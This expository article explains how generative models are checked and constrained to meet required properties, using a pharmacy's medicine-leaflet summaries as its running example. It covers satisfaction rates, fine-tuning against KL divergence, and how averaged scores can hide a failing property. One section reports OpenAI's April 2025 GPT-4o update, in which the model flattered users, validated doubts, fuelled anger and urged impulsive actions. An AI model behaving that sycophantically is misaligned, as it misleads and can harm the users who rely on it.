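# Guaranteeing that a generative model's outputs meet each required property

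## Generative models, properties and constraints

A generative model is a program that learns from a collection of examples, such as sentences, photographs, molecules or simulated physical fields, and then produces new items that resemble them. It learns a probability distribution, a rule that assigns more probability to some possible outputs than to others, and each output is a random draw from that distribution. In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) attributes the different answers to identical prompts entirely to these independent random draws. The same request can therefore return a good output now and a bad one a minute later, even though the model has not changed.

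Suppose a pharmacy uses a model to summarise official medicine leaflets for patients to take home. Each summary must state the correct dose, stay under a length limit, use plain language and invent no claims. Each of these is a property, one thing that an output must satisfy. A constraint requires the model's outputs to have a property to a stated degree. If a leaflet says 10 mg once a day, one summary may state this dose correctly and another summary of the same leaflet may say 10 mg twice a day. Kraishan (2026), in *PlainPairs*, collected 35,177 US prescription labels that carry a text written for patients, which could be used to test such a model.

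### How a model draws an output

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the request and the text so far, and a decoding rule then picks one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) treats this as the extreme case of sampling, in which one token has all the probability. Random sampling draws a token in proportion to the probabilities, usually after some adjustment. A temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one, so values of $T$ below 1 favour the most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.9. Aboulalaâ explains that if implausible tokens hold 3% of the probability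 at each step and are not removed, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one, and the model then continues from that mistake.

Suppose the leaflet gives a dose of 10 mg, and where the dose belongs in the summary, the model assigns 92% probability to "10", 6% to "20" and 2% to "100". Plain sampling writes a wrong dose in 8 out of 100 summaries. At temperature 0.5 the error rate falls below 1 in 200, and greedy decoding always writes the correct dose here. But if the model assigns 55% to a wrong number for another leaflet, greedy decoding gets that dose wrong every time. Greedy decoding also produces flat, repetitive prose, which is why deployed chat systems sample. According to Aboulalaâ, several leading models now accept only their own sampling settings.

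Models for images, molecules and physical fields mostly start from noise. Mirafzali and Marinescu (2026), in *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models*, describe them as transport: the sampler takes random numbers from a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian, and moves them until they approximately follow the distribution of the data. To train a diffusion model, engineers add noise to real examples over many steps, often around 1,000, and train a network to undo one step at a time. Generation starts from fresh noise and runs the learned steps. Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*, write each step as a small move in a learned direction plus some fresh noise. In symbols,

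$$x_{\text{new}} = x + h\,v(x,t) + s(t)\sqrt{h}\,z .$$

Here $x$ is the unfinished sample, which for a 1,024 × 1,024 colour image is about 3.1 million numbers. The network supplies the direction $v$, $h$ is the step size, and $s$ sets how much fresh Gaussian noise $z$ is added. The time $t$ decreases to zero, when the sample is complete. Early steps determine the coarse structure, and later ones fill in detail.

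A flow-matching model typically sets $s$ to zero. The sampler then solves an ordinary differential equation, so the starting noise is the only source of randomness and determines the output (*Statistical Inference via Generative Models*, 2026). Mirafzali and Marinescu note that, under mild conditions, every diffusion has a deterministic flow with the same distribution at each moment. Apart from numerical error, the diffusion and its matching flow would therefore produce finished outputs with a given property equally often.

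### What a checker can decide

A checker is a program, learned model or person that decides whether an output has a property, or scores how far it does. Of the four properties of a leaflet summary, a program can check the length exactly, and also the dose if the leaflet gives a fixed one. A learned model or a person must check that the language is plain and that the summary contains no invented claims.

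Length is easy to check because a program can count the words, and the count is indisputable once "word" is defined. *Medication Guides*, a 2023 proposal from the FDA, the US drug regulator, would limit patient information for prescription medicines to one page. Meeting a limit can be harder than checking it. In *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries*, the hospital's original texts had a median of 287 words, while the simplified versions had medians of 381.5 under one prompt and 866 under another.

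A program can check a dose by comparing the amount, unit and frequency in the summary with a reference entry, but it first has to find them. Kraishan wrote a fixed rule that finds doses in label text. In a small hand check by one reader, the rule was right about all ten items it flagged and all ten it left out. Judging a dose takes more than finding it. A dose that depends on body weight or kidney function needs a reference entry for every case, and a program can't convert "take two in the morning" to milligrams unless it knows the tablet's strength. The pharmacy can avoid much of this difficulty by requiring the summary to state the dose in a set form.

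Plain language looks as if a program could check it, because readability formulas exist. The Flesch-Kincaid grade, for instance, is

$$0.39\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59,$$

which people read as a US school grade. US rules ask for understandable language in patients' Medication Guides without naming a grade. When Kraishan applied two formulas to 7,182 guides, the median was 8.67 by Flesch-Kincaid and 11.10 by SMOG, a formula built on words of three or more syllables. With a limit at grade 8, 71.9% of the guides fail on the first formula and 99.2% on the second. Layout matters as well: the same guides score about two grades higher by Flesch-Kincaid when a data file has run their lists together into long sentences.

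Readers can find a text much clearer even when its readability scores barely change. The review *Large language models and artificial intelligence* describes a study in which Cork and Hopcroft had ChatGPT-4 rewrite clinic letters in simpler language. Four of five readability formulas showed no significant change, yet 15 patient representatives rated their understanding of the diagnosis at 4.41 out of 5 for the rewritten letters, against 2.61 for the originals. The sample is small, but the gap is large. A program can compute a readability formula exactly, but the formula is only a proxy for how well readers understand the text.

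Invented claims are even harder to catch. *Enhancing the Readability of Online Patient Education Materials Using Large Language Models* describes an American Cancer Society page that warned that a kind of breast growth can sometimes be painful. The language model Claude's simplified version told readers that the growths "won't hurt you". A list of forbidden words would not catch this error, because finding it requires comparing the meaning of two texts, which takes a person or a learned model. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *ReLay*, used two automatic methods on health summaries: claim verification, which tests statements against a source, and a language model acting as judge.

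The properties can also conflict. *FactPICO* (2024) found a clear trade-off between simplicity and factual accuracy in machine-written summaries of medical trials, with more invented information in summaries from GPT-4 and Llama-2 than in those from the less capable Alpaca. Tests by Chan and colleagues, which included the newer GPT-5.2, suggest that the trade-off persists. Their 50 lay readers understood summaries tailored to their own questions better than expert-written ones, but the tailoring methods could also increase the risk of invented content. (All the readers saw the expert-written summaries first, so practice may account for some of the gain.) If clarity and accuracy were averaged into a single score, that score could rise while accuracy fell.

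### Satisfaction rates

With a checker in hand, one can say how often a property holds. The satisfaction rate is the probability that an output drawn from the model has the property, for a stated distribution of inputs and a stated way of sampling. For a single request $x$, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, define it as the total probability of all the responses that pass:

$$P(x) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[\,y \text{ passes the checker}\,],$$

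where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model answers $x$ with $y$, and the bracket counts 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Their term for a checker is an oracle, and it may be anything from a string match to a language model as judge, provided that it always gives the same verdict on the same response. They are explicit that any guarantee holds only relative to the oracle. If the judge overlooks invented side effects, the sum counts summaries with invented side effects as passes.

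Over many requests, the satisfaction rate is the average of $P(x)$ over the distribution of inputs, so a rate for common tablets is a poor guide to the rate for children's injections. The rate depends just as much on the sampler. In the example where the model puts 92% probability on the correct number, the dose property has a satisfaction rate of 92% at temperature 1 and about 99.5% at temperature 0.5, with the same model and leaflet. Under greedy decoding, each request has a rate of either 0 or 1, so an overall rate between the two can only come from averaging over different leaflets.

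The joint satisfaction rate is the probability that an output has all the required properties. It cannot exceed the lowest of the separate rates or fall below one minus the sum of the separate failure rates. If each of the four leaflet properties holds in 95% of summaries, between 80% and 95% of summaries have all four. The figure is 95% if the failures all fall on the same summaries and 80% if no summary has more than one failure. Even at a satisfaction rate of 99% for the dose, a pharmacy chain that hands out 10,000 summaries should expect about 100 wrong doses.

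### Rewards, fine-tuning and KL divergence

When a rate is too low, the usual remedy is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, on less data than the original training took, to change some of its behaviour. The target is often a reward, a number that scores an output. The reward can come from a checker, which might give 1 for a correct dose and 0 for a wrong one, or from a learned model of what people prefer. Reward alone is a poor target because a model rewarded only for the correct dose could get the full reward by replying "10 mg once a day", which is useless as a summary.

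Developers therefore usually also penalise distance from the original model, and the common measure of it is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For a changed distribution $p$ and an original $q$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous outputs such as images. It is zero only when the two distributions agree, and infinite when $p$ can produce something that $q$ never would. It also depends on the order of the two. Take an original model that states the correct dose in 90% of summaries and a changed one that does so in 99% and otherwise keeps the same relative probabilities. The divergence of the changed model from the original is then about 0.07 (with natural logarithms), and with the roles swapped it is about 0.14.

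Nobody can compute this sum over every possible text or image, so it is broken into steps. For text, it splits into one term for each successive token. For diffusion models, *Composition and Alignment of Diffusion Models using Constrained Learning* (Khalafi, Hounie and colleagues, 2025) compares the original and fine-tuned networks at each denoising step when training towards rewards. This gives the divergence between whole sampling paths, which is never smaller than the divergence between the finished images.

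Fine-tuning of this kind looks for the distribution $p$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[r(y)] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q),$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from $q$. The exact solution multiplies the original probability of each output by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescales. With a reward of 1 for a correct dose, that multiplies the odds of a correct dose by $e^{1/\beta}$. Going from 90% to 99% means going from odds of 9 to 1 to odds of 99 to 1, a factor of 11, which requires $\beta$ of about 0.42. A real network only approximates this solution, so the arithmetic shows what the objective asks for and not what training will deliver.

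Staying close to the original model does not protect any particular property either. Suppose the original gets the dose right in 99% of summaries, and fine-tuning for plainer language lowers that to 90%. Wrong doses are then ten times as common, yet the KL divergence from the original model can be as low as 0.14, or less than 0.0004 per token in a 400-token summary. A developer who watched only the plain-language reward and the KL divergence could easily miss the increase in errors.

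The pharmacy needs to know whether each property holds often enough, which might mean a decent average score, a rate such as 99%, or no exceptions. This is hard to check because the model can write far more summaries than anyone could read, and the checkers for two of the four properties make mistakes.

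## How an average score hides a failing property

An aggregate score combines results across several properties, inputs or outputs into one number, usually by a weighted average. Developers use these scores to compare versions of a model and as rewards in fine-tuning. The score can rise while a required property gets worse, because gains on other properties or inputs outweigh the loss.

### Trading one property for another

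If the pharmacy has a reward for each of its four properties, the combined reward for a summary $y$ is

$$R(y)=\sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\,r_i(y),$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for property $i$, and the weights $w_i$ are positive and add up to one. Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, use the same sum for image models that have to serve several goals. They point out that a model tuned on a single reward may do much worse on another, which is a good reason to put every goal into the objective. But a goal that is in the objective can still lose out to the others. The average of $R$ stays the same if property 1 improves by some amount and property 2 worsens by $w_1/w_2$ times that amount. With equal weights, properties trade point for point.

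Suppose each of the four properties holds in 90% of summaries, and a new version of the model changes the rates as follows.

| Property | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct dose | 90% | 99% |
| Within the length limit | 90% | 99% |
| Plain language | 90% | 99% |
| No invented claims | 90% | 75% |
| Average | 90% | 93% |

The average score rises by 3 points because three properties gain 9 points each while the fourth loses 15. As a result of that loss, 2,500 out of 10,000 summaries now contain an invented claim, up from 1,000.

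The rate for invented claims could have fallen as low as 60% without pulling the average below its old value, if the other three rates had risen to 100%. In general, if $m$ properties have an average rate of $a$, the lowest rate can be $1-m(1-a)$, or zero if that is negative. Four properties averaging 93% could therefore include one at 72%, and twenty averaging 95% could include one that fails every time.

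Giving invented claims a larger weight makes the trade less attractive. If that property has weight $w$ and the other three share the rest equally, the score changes by $9-24w$ points in this example, which is negative once $w$ exceeds 0.375. But the pharmacy would have had to choose such a weight before it knew what the trade would be. Even with a weight of 0.9, the rate can fall by about a point without lowering the score if the other three become perfect.

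Whether fine-tuning makes such a trade depends on how the properties go together in the model's outputs. In the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective with $R$ as the reward, the average of $r_j$ changes at the following rate as $\beta$ falls and the reward counts for more:

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[r_j]}{d(1/\beta)}=\operatorname{Cov}(r_j,R)=w_j\operatorname{Var}(r_j)+\sum_{i\neq j}w_i\operatorname{Cov}(r_j,r_i).$$

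The variance term comes from property $j$'s own weight and is never negative. A covariance is negative when outputs that score high on property $j$ tend to score low on another property. If the negative covariances outweigh the variance term, the average score for property $j$ falls.

With equal weights and pass-or-fail rewards, the exact solution in the pharmacy's case raises all four rates from their starting value of 90%. A trained network can still miss that solution and end up with the rates in the table, and the average would still show an improvement. Even the exact solution can lower a rate if the rewards are graded on a wide scale or if a weight is very small.

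If a property has zero weight in the reward, any negative covariance between that property and the rest of the reward is enough for training to make it less common. Suppose the model writes half its summaries in a simple style and half in a careful style, and 80% of the simple summaries and all of the careful ones are free of invented claims. If the developer rewards only plain language, the model moves towards the simple style, and the share of summaries without invented claims drops from 90% towards 80%.

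### The joint rate can hide the loss too

The joint satisfaction rate can also hide the failing property, even though it counts a summary only if all four properties hold. Given the separate rates, it lies between 60% and 90% for the old version and between 72% and 75% for the new one. If failures on different properties are independent, it rose from $0.9^4$, or about 66%, to $0.99^3\times 0.75$, or about 73%. Invented claims are two and a half times as common in the new version as in the old one.

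The joint rate could also have fallen. If the old version's failures were all in the same tenth of its summaries, its joint rate was 90%, and the new version's is at most 75%. The pharmacy can't tell from the separate rates which of these happened, so it has to count the summaries that pass all four checks for each version.

The value of a higher joint rate depends on what happens to faulty summaries. If a pharmacist reads every summary and reliably discards the faulty ones, the new version saves work. If the summaries go straight to patients, the pharmacy has exchanged many mild faults for serious ones. The joint rate doesn't show this, because a summary that runs ten words over the limit lowers it as much as one that invents a reassurance.

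Requiring a minimum joint rate protects every property, since the joint rate can't exceed the lowest separate rate. The new version would fail a 90% minimum for the joint rate, as would the old one unless all its failures overlapped. But the new version could pass if the rule were only that the joint rate must not fall.

The lower end of the range comes from the union bound:

$$\Pr(\text{at least one property fails})\;\le\;\sum_{i}\Pr(\text{property } i \text{ fails}).$$

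The bound holds however the failures overlap, because the right-hand side counts a summary with two faults twice and the left-hand side counts it once. If ten properties each hold in 99% of outputs, up to 10% of outputs can fail at least one of them, so the guaranteed joint rate is only 90%. If the failures were independent, the joint rate would be 90.4%, so the bound is not especially pessimistic here. To guarantee 99% jointly, the developer can require 99.9% for each of the ten, or divide the one percentage point of permitted failures unequally and give most of it to the properties that are hardest to meet. With a hundred properties at 99% each, the guaranteed joint rate falls to zero.

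The failure rates sum to $m(1-a)$, so the guaranteed joint rate depends on the individual pass rates only through their average. The 72% floor on any single property's pass rate is also the lowest possible joint rate. An average close to 100% is therefore informative when there are few properties, but it becomes less informative as more are added.

### Averaging over inputs

A rate for a single property can mislead in the same way, because it is an average over requests. If a share $\pi_g$ of requests belongs to group $g$, and the property holds in a fraction $P_g$ of the outputs for that group, the overall rate is

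$$P=\sum_g \pi_g P_g .$$

Suppose 95% of the pharmacy's requests concern ordinary tablets and 5% concern children's liquid medicines, where the dose depends on body weight. The old version gets the dose right in 94% of summaries in both groups. The new version gets it right in 98% of summaries for tablets and 60% for children's medicines. The overall rate rises from 94% to 96.1%. In 10,000 summaries, the number of wrong doses drops from 600 to 390, but the number for children's medicines rises from 30 to 200.

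The smaller the group, the less we can infer about it from the overall pass rate. Every failure could fall within one group, so an overall rate of $P$ guarantees no more than a rate of $1-(1-P)/\pi_g$ for a group that makes up a share $\pi_g$ of requests. For the children's medicines, an overall rate of 96.1% guarantees only 22%. An overall rate of 99% guarantees nothing about a group that makes up 1% of requests or less.

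The worse of two versions can even get the higher average score when they are tested on different mixes of requests. Suppose an old version scores 98% on tablets and 70% on children's medicines, and is tested on equal numbers of each. A new version scores 96% and 65%, and is tested on nine tablets for every children's medicine. The overall rate rises from 84% to 92.9%, although the new version is worse in both groups. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Testing both versions on the same inputs prevents it, but a loss in a small group still shows up only if someone defines the group and reports its score separately.

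### Equal weights and separate thresholds in image models

Khalafi and colleagues compared a weighted sum with separate thresholds in fine-tuning the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion v1.5. The reward was MPS, which scores images by predicted human preference. Rewards of this kind tend to give higher scores to images with strong colours and sharp, high-contrast texture, and an image model tuned on such a reward alone overdoes both. The researchers therefore added two penalties, or regularisers. The saturation penalty depends on how far the strongest of the three colour values in each pixel exceeds the weakest, and the local-contrast penalty depends on how far the brightness of each pixel differs from its brightness in a blurred copy of the image.

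They put the three scores on a common scale by subtracting the original model's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that zero means no change and higher is better for all three. In one arm, each score had a fixed weight of 0.2. The model improved on the regularisers, but its average MPS reward, the measure of image appeal that fine-tuning was supposed to raise, went down.

In the other arm, each score had its own threshold: 0.5 for MPS, 0.5 for saturation and 0.25 for local contrast. The weights were adjusted during training. On the original scales, the thresholds require raising the average MPS score from 5.24 to about 7.01 and cutting average saturation from 0.106 to about 0.071. This time none of the three scores was sacrificed for the others, but Khalafi and colleagues call the result only "near feasible", meaning the model came close to the thresholds without meeting all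 of them. Each arm took 33 minutes on a single graphics processor.

They also varied the thresholds on the two regularisers, in runs with MPS and in runs with PickScore, another learned preference reward. The shortfalls below are in standard deviations of the original model's scores. A negative number means that the model passed the threshold with room to spare. (The paper doesn't define the sign, but only scores with negative numbers ended with a weight of zero, which fits this reading.)

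| Preference reward | Threshold for both regularisers | Contrast shortfall | Saturation shortfall | KL divergence from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPS | 0.25 | −0.245 | −0.126 | 0.177 |
| MPS | 0.5 | −0.985 | 0.060 | 0.296 |
| MPS | 1.0 | −0.381 | 0.052 | 0.332 |
| PickScore | 0.25 | −0.684 | −0.025 | 0.136 |
| PickScore | 0.5 | −1.011 | −0.060 | 0.109 |
| PickScore | 1.0 | 0.661 | 0.062 | 0.293 |

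Most of the misses are small, which agrees with the researchers' remark that violations were typically minimal for thresholds up to 1.0. In the last row, however, with PickScore and a threshold of 1.0, the contrast score gained only about a third of what the threshold required. Someone who sets a threshold in training still has to measure whether the finished model meets it.

Another experiment used four preference rewards together (MPS, PickScore, HPS and an aesthetic score), each with a threshold of 0.5. The researchers trained on the names of 45 animals and kept six others for evaluation. With equal weights, the model overfitted to one reward and neglected HPS, which was harder to improve. With thresholds, all four rewards rose to about the required level, and the model stayed closer to the original model, as measured by KL divergence. Training took slightly longer, at 64 minutes instead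 of 60.

These comparisons are stronger evidence against equal weights than against weighted sums in general. Khalafi and colleagues prove that the best model that meets the thresholds is also the exact solution for a particular weighted sum. A developer who knew those weights could have used them from the start. Thresholds provide a way to find the weights, and a person can set thresholds without knowing how hard each reward is to improve.

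Fixed equal weights also did badly when the researchers combined models they had already fine-tuned. They made five versions of Stable Diffusion, each tuned on one reward (the four above and ImageReward), and merged them by averaging their directions at every denoising step. On a scale where 0% is the original model and 100% is the version tuned on that reward alone, the equal-weight average lowered some rewards by up to 30%. It was also much further from the version tuned on the aesthetic score than from the others.

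Their alternative chose the weights to minimize the largest of the five KL divergences, and this gave higher values for all the rewards. The experiment set no thresholds on the rewards. The higher rewards followed from constraints that limited the distance from each of the five models.

The same method helped with pairs of prompts such as "a pineapple" and "a volcano", where a model may draw one and leave out the other. The researchers scored each image by its worse-matched prompt, so a good match to one prompt could not make up for a poor match to the other. Over 50 pairs, this score averaged 22.1 for a single combined prompt, 22.7 for equal weights and 22.9 for the constrained weights on CLIP, a measure of how well an image fits a text. On BLIP, a similar measure, the averages were 0.204, 0.252 and 0.268. The gains over equal weights are modest but appear on both measures, and a small test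 with generated sound gave the same order.

All the fine-tuning thresholds here apply to average rewards, not to the share of images that pass. An average gain of half a standard deviation could mean that every image improved by that much, or that one in ten improved by five standard deviations and the rest didn't improve. If a user needs, say, 99% of images to stay below some level of saturation, an average reward that meets its threshold doesn't show that they do. The preference rewards are also learned models that make errors, so people may not prefer an image with a higher score.

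### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A related failure occurred in GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see a problem. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

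OpenAI trains such updates with weighted reward signals that cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. In its early assessment, the company said that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

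OpenAI doesn't give the weights, but an example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an agreeable answer scores 0.2 lower than a candid one on the primary signal, which has weight 1. Training then favours the candid answer. If user ratings are added with weight 0.5, and the agreeable answer scores 0.5 higher on those, its total is now 0.05 higher. Training then favours the agreeable answer, even though the primary signal is unchanged.

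Before release, offline evaluations on fixed sets of questions covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, with generally good results. A small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. Staff who knew the company's standards for model behaviour also spent time talking to the model. Some said it "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly named sycophancy.

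No evaluation in OpenAI's release process tracked sycophancy, even though the company had discussed the risk for some time and its published guidelines discourage the behaviour. Its research on emotional reliance and on models that mirror their users was not yet part of the process. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good metrics against a few testers' unease. It relied on the metrics, and later called that the wrong decision.

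Anyone who reads the fourth row of the pharmacy's table can see the loss, but OpenAI's release tests didn't measure sycophancy, so breaking down their results by property would not have revealed it. The A/B test made matters worse because it measured approval, which flattery can raise. An average over users could also hide harm to the few who came to the model angry or in distress. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, conceded that a single default personality can't suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

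The account is limited evidence. OpenAI wrote it within days, presents its explanation only as a belief, and doesn't report how often the model gave sycophantic answers before or after the update. The account does show that a model can do well on a company's own aggregate measures while a behaviour the company wants to avoid becomes bad enough to force a withdrawal. It is unclear how much of that was due to the weights. OpenAI's remedies included adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process and committing to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

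### What aggregates are good for

Aggregate scores are still useful. With four separate rates, two versions of a model often can't be ranked, because each is better on some property. A rule that no measured rate may fall isn't workable either. Suppose a new version is exactly as good as the old one on all four properties, and the pharmacy tests both on fresh samples. Each measured rate is about as likely to fall as to rise, so if the errors are independent, at least one will fall about 15 times out of 16, and the rule will reject a harmless change.

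Averages are also less noisy than the separate rates. If the true rate is 90%, a measurement on 400 summaries has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. An average of four such rates has a standard error of 0.75 points if the errors are independent, and a somewhat larger one if failures tend to fall on the same summaries. The average can therefore reveal a small general improvement that none of the separate rates could establish. Splitting the results into smaller groups increases the noise. Only about 20 of the 400 summaries would concern children's medicines, and the standard error for that group would be nearly 7 points.

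Choosing weights also forces people to state how much of one property they would give up for another. If a developer finds the exact maximum of a weighted sum with positive weights, no other available model is better on one of the averages without being worse on another. Choosing among these best compromises is then a matter of taste, and in some applications that choice belongs to the user. In *Diffusion Blend*, Cheng, Doudi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one image model for each reward and blended the models at every denoising step, using weights that the user sets when requesting an image. For the prompt "a blue colored apple", a user can ask for a closer match to the words or for a prettier image. The blends often came close to models fine-tuned separately for each choice of weights.

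A little less realism may be acceptable in a picture of an apple if the picture is more beautiful, but plainer language in a medicine leaflet doesn't make up for an invented claim. The pharmacy can rule out such trade-offs and still rank versions by their average score if it first discards every version that falls below a minimum on any property, either overall or in any group of patients it has singled out. If at least 90% of summaries had to be free of invented claims, the new version would be discarded, whatever its average.

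## What each kind of guarantee says

A rule that at least 90% of summaries must be free of invented claims sets a minimum rate. A developer could instead limit an average, limit how bad the worst few outputs are, or forbid violations altogether. To compare these options, let $C$ be the score of a randomly drawn output, scaled so that a score above zero is a violation. For the length limit, $C$ can be the number of words over the limit, so a summary 20 words under the limit has a score of −20.

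| Constraint | Formula | Applied to the length limit, with $\varepsilon=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | $\mathbb{E}[C]\le 0$ | The average length is within the limit |
| Probability | $\Pr(C\le 0)\ge 1-\varepsilon$ | At least 99% of summaries are within the limit |
| Tail | $\mathrm{CVaR}_{\varepsilon}(C)\le 0$ | The average length of the longest 1% is within the limit |
| Every-sample | $\Pr(C\le 0)=1$ | No summary is over the limit |

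Here $\varepsilon$ is a small fraction of outputs, and CVaR (conditional value at risk) is the average cost of the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of outputs. The every-sample constraint implies the other three. The tail constraint implies both the expectation constraint and the probability constraint with the same $\varepsilon$. The expectation and probability constraints don't imply each other in general.

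Engineers who train robots use more variants, because a robot can break a rule at any moment of a run. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) describe seven in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Some limit the total penalty over a run, and others limit the penalty at each step. They call a probability constraint a chance constraint, as control engineers do.

### What an average allows

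Suppose a checker scores plain language from 0 to 1, and the average score $S$ over all summaries is 0.9. Some summaries may still score below 0.5, and Markov's inequality limits how many. For any quantity $D$ that is never negative, the outputs with $D\ge a$ contribute at least $a\Pr(D\ge a)$ to the average of $D$, so $\Pr(D\ge a)\le \mathbb{E}[D]/a$. If $D$ is the shortfall $1-S$, its average is 0.1, and

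$$\Pr(S<0.5)\le\Pr(D\ge 0.5)\le\frac{0.1}{0.5}=0.2 .$$

Up to 20% of the summaries can therefore score below 0.5. For example, the average is 0.9 if 19.96% of the summaries score 0.499 and the rest score 1. To guarantee that at most 1% score below 0.5, the pharmacy would have to require an average of 0.995.

An average constraint on a bounded score implies a probability constraint, but usually a weak one. The reverse doesn't hold, since a model that scores exactly 0.5 on every summary never falls below 0.5 but averages far below 0.9. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly notes that, for robots, a suitable limit on average accumulated cost can imply a limit on the probability of leaving a safe region, but the two are not equivalent.

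Markov's inequality doesn't apply if the cost has no lower bound. Suppose 90% of summaries are one word under the length limit and 10% are nine words over it. The average cost is $0.9\times(-1)+0.1\times 9=0$, so the expectation constraint holds even though one summary in ten breaks the limit. It also holds if 99% of summaries are one word over and the other 1% are 99 words under.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". In its example, a language model answers one prompt with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of +5. The average is −2.5, although the second answer is unsafe. Peng, Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned a model whose average cost already met the limit, though nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training with the expectation constraint did not make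 the model safer, because the model already satisfied it.

The number of unsafe answers did fall when Peng and colleagues replaced $C$ with $\max(C,0)$, which gives no credit for being safer than necessary. The average of $\max(C,0)$ is zero only if violations have probability zero, so requiring a zero average amounts to the every-sample constraint. They don't claim to meet this constraint, and they describe finding a model that gives no unsafe answers as notoriously challenging, if not impossible.

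For a yes-or-no property, the expectation and probability constraints are the same thing. If an output scores 1 when it has the property and 0 when it doesn't, its average score is the satisfaction rate. Huan, Lu and Aeron (2026), in *Primal-Dual Flow Matching for Sample-Wise Constrained Generation*, use this identity to state a required rate $b$ as a requirement on an average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{C\le 0\}\big]=\Pr(C\le 0)\ge b .$$

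The pharmacy can therefore turn a graded score into a rate by applying the pass mark to each summary before averaging, but the rate doesn't reflect how severe the errors are. If the correct dose is 10 mg, a summary that gives 11 mg counts the same as one that gives 100 mg.

### Requiring no violations at all

A language model ordinarily gives every token a positive probability, so it can output a wrong dose unless the decoding rule removes tokens. Fine-tuning can lower the probability of a wrong dose but not bring it to zero. Huan and colleagues train models to match their data as closely as possible while meeting a required rate $b$, which they keep below 1. If the data contain violations and the model can't produce any, the KL divergence of the data from the model is infinite, so the objective can't rank the models that comply.

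In *Conditional Diffusion Guidance under Hard Constraint*, Guo, Tang and Xu (2026) study diffusion models whose samples must meet a constraint with probability one. They point out that adding a reward or a penalty generally doesn't achieve this. They derive a correction to the direction of each denoising step, based on the probability that the unfinished sample will end up meeting the constraint. With a perfect model and the exact correction, every finished sample would meet the constraint.

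In practice, a network has to learn the correction, and it makes errors. Guo and colleagues therefore bound the total variation distance between the learned sampler's output distribution and the ideal one. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. If it is at most 0.02, at least 98% of the learned sampler's outputs meet the constraint, because all of the ideal sampler's outputs do. The guarantee is therefore only probabilistic, even though the constraint allows no violations. Samplers that block or repair violating outputs can give a stronger guarantee when the checker is exact.

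### Limiting the worst outputs

A probability constraint limits how often violations occur but not how bad they are. Suppose 99.5% of summaries are one word under the length limit and the other 0.5% are 1,000 words over. A 99% probability constraint holds, but the longest 1% of summaries are on average 499.5 words over. The average over all summaries is about four words over, so the expectation constraint fails.

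Conditional value at risk measures this tail. If the cost varies continuously, one finds the cost that only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of outputs exceed, called the value at risk, and averages the costs beyond it. A formula that also works when many outputs have the same cost is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\varepsilon}(C)=\min_{\eta}\left\{\eta+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\eta,0)\big]\right\},$$

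and the value at risk is a choice of $\eta$ that attains the minimum. In the example with 90% of summaries at −1 and 10% at +9, take $\varepsilon=0.2$. The value at risk is −1, and the formula gives $-1+5\times(0.1\times 10)=4$. This is the average over the worst fifth of summaries, half of which cost +9 and half −1. With rewards in place of costs, the worst outputs are those with the lowest rewards, and *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) uses CVaR in that form.

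If $\mathrm{CVaR}_{\varepsilon}(C)\le 0$, the violation rate is at most $\varepsilon$. If the rate were higher, the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of outputs would all be violations, and their average cost would be positive. The overall average cost is also at most zero, because it never exceeds the average over the worst outputs. Engineers often replace a constraint on the probability of violation, which is hard to optimise, with this stricter CVaR constraint, which is easier to handle. *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Optimization under Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2018) calls the stricter constraint a conservative approximation.

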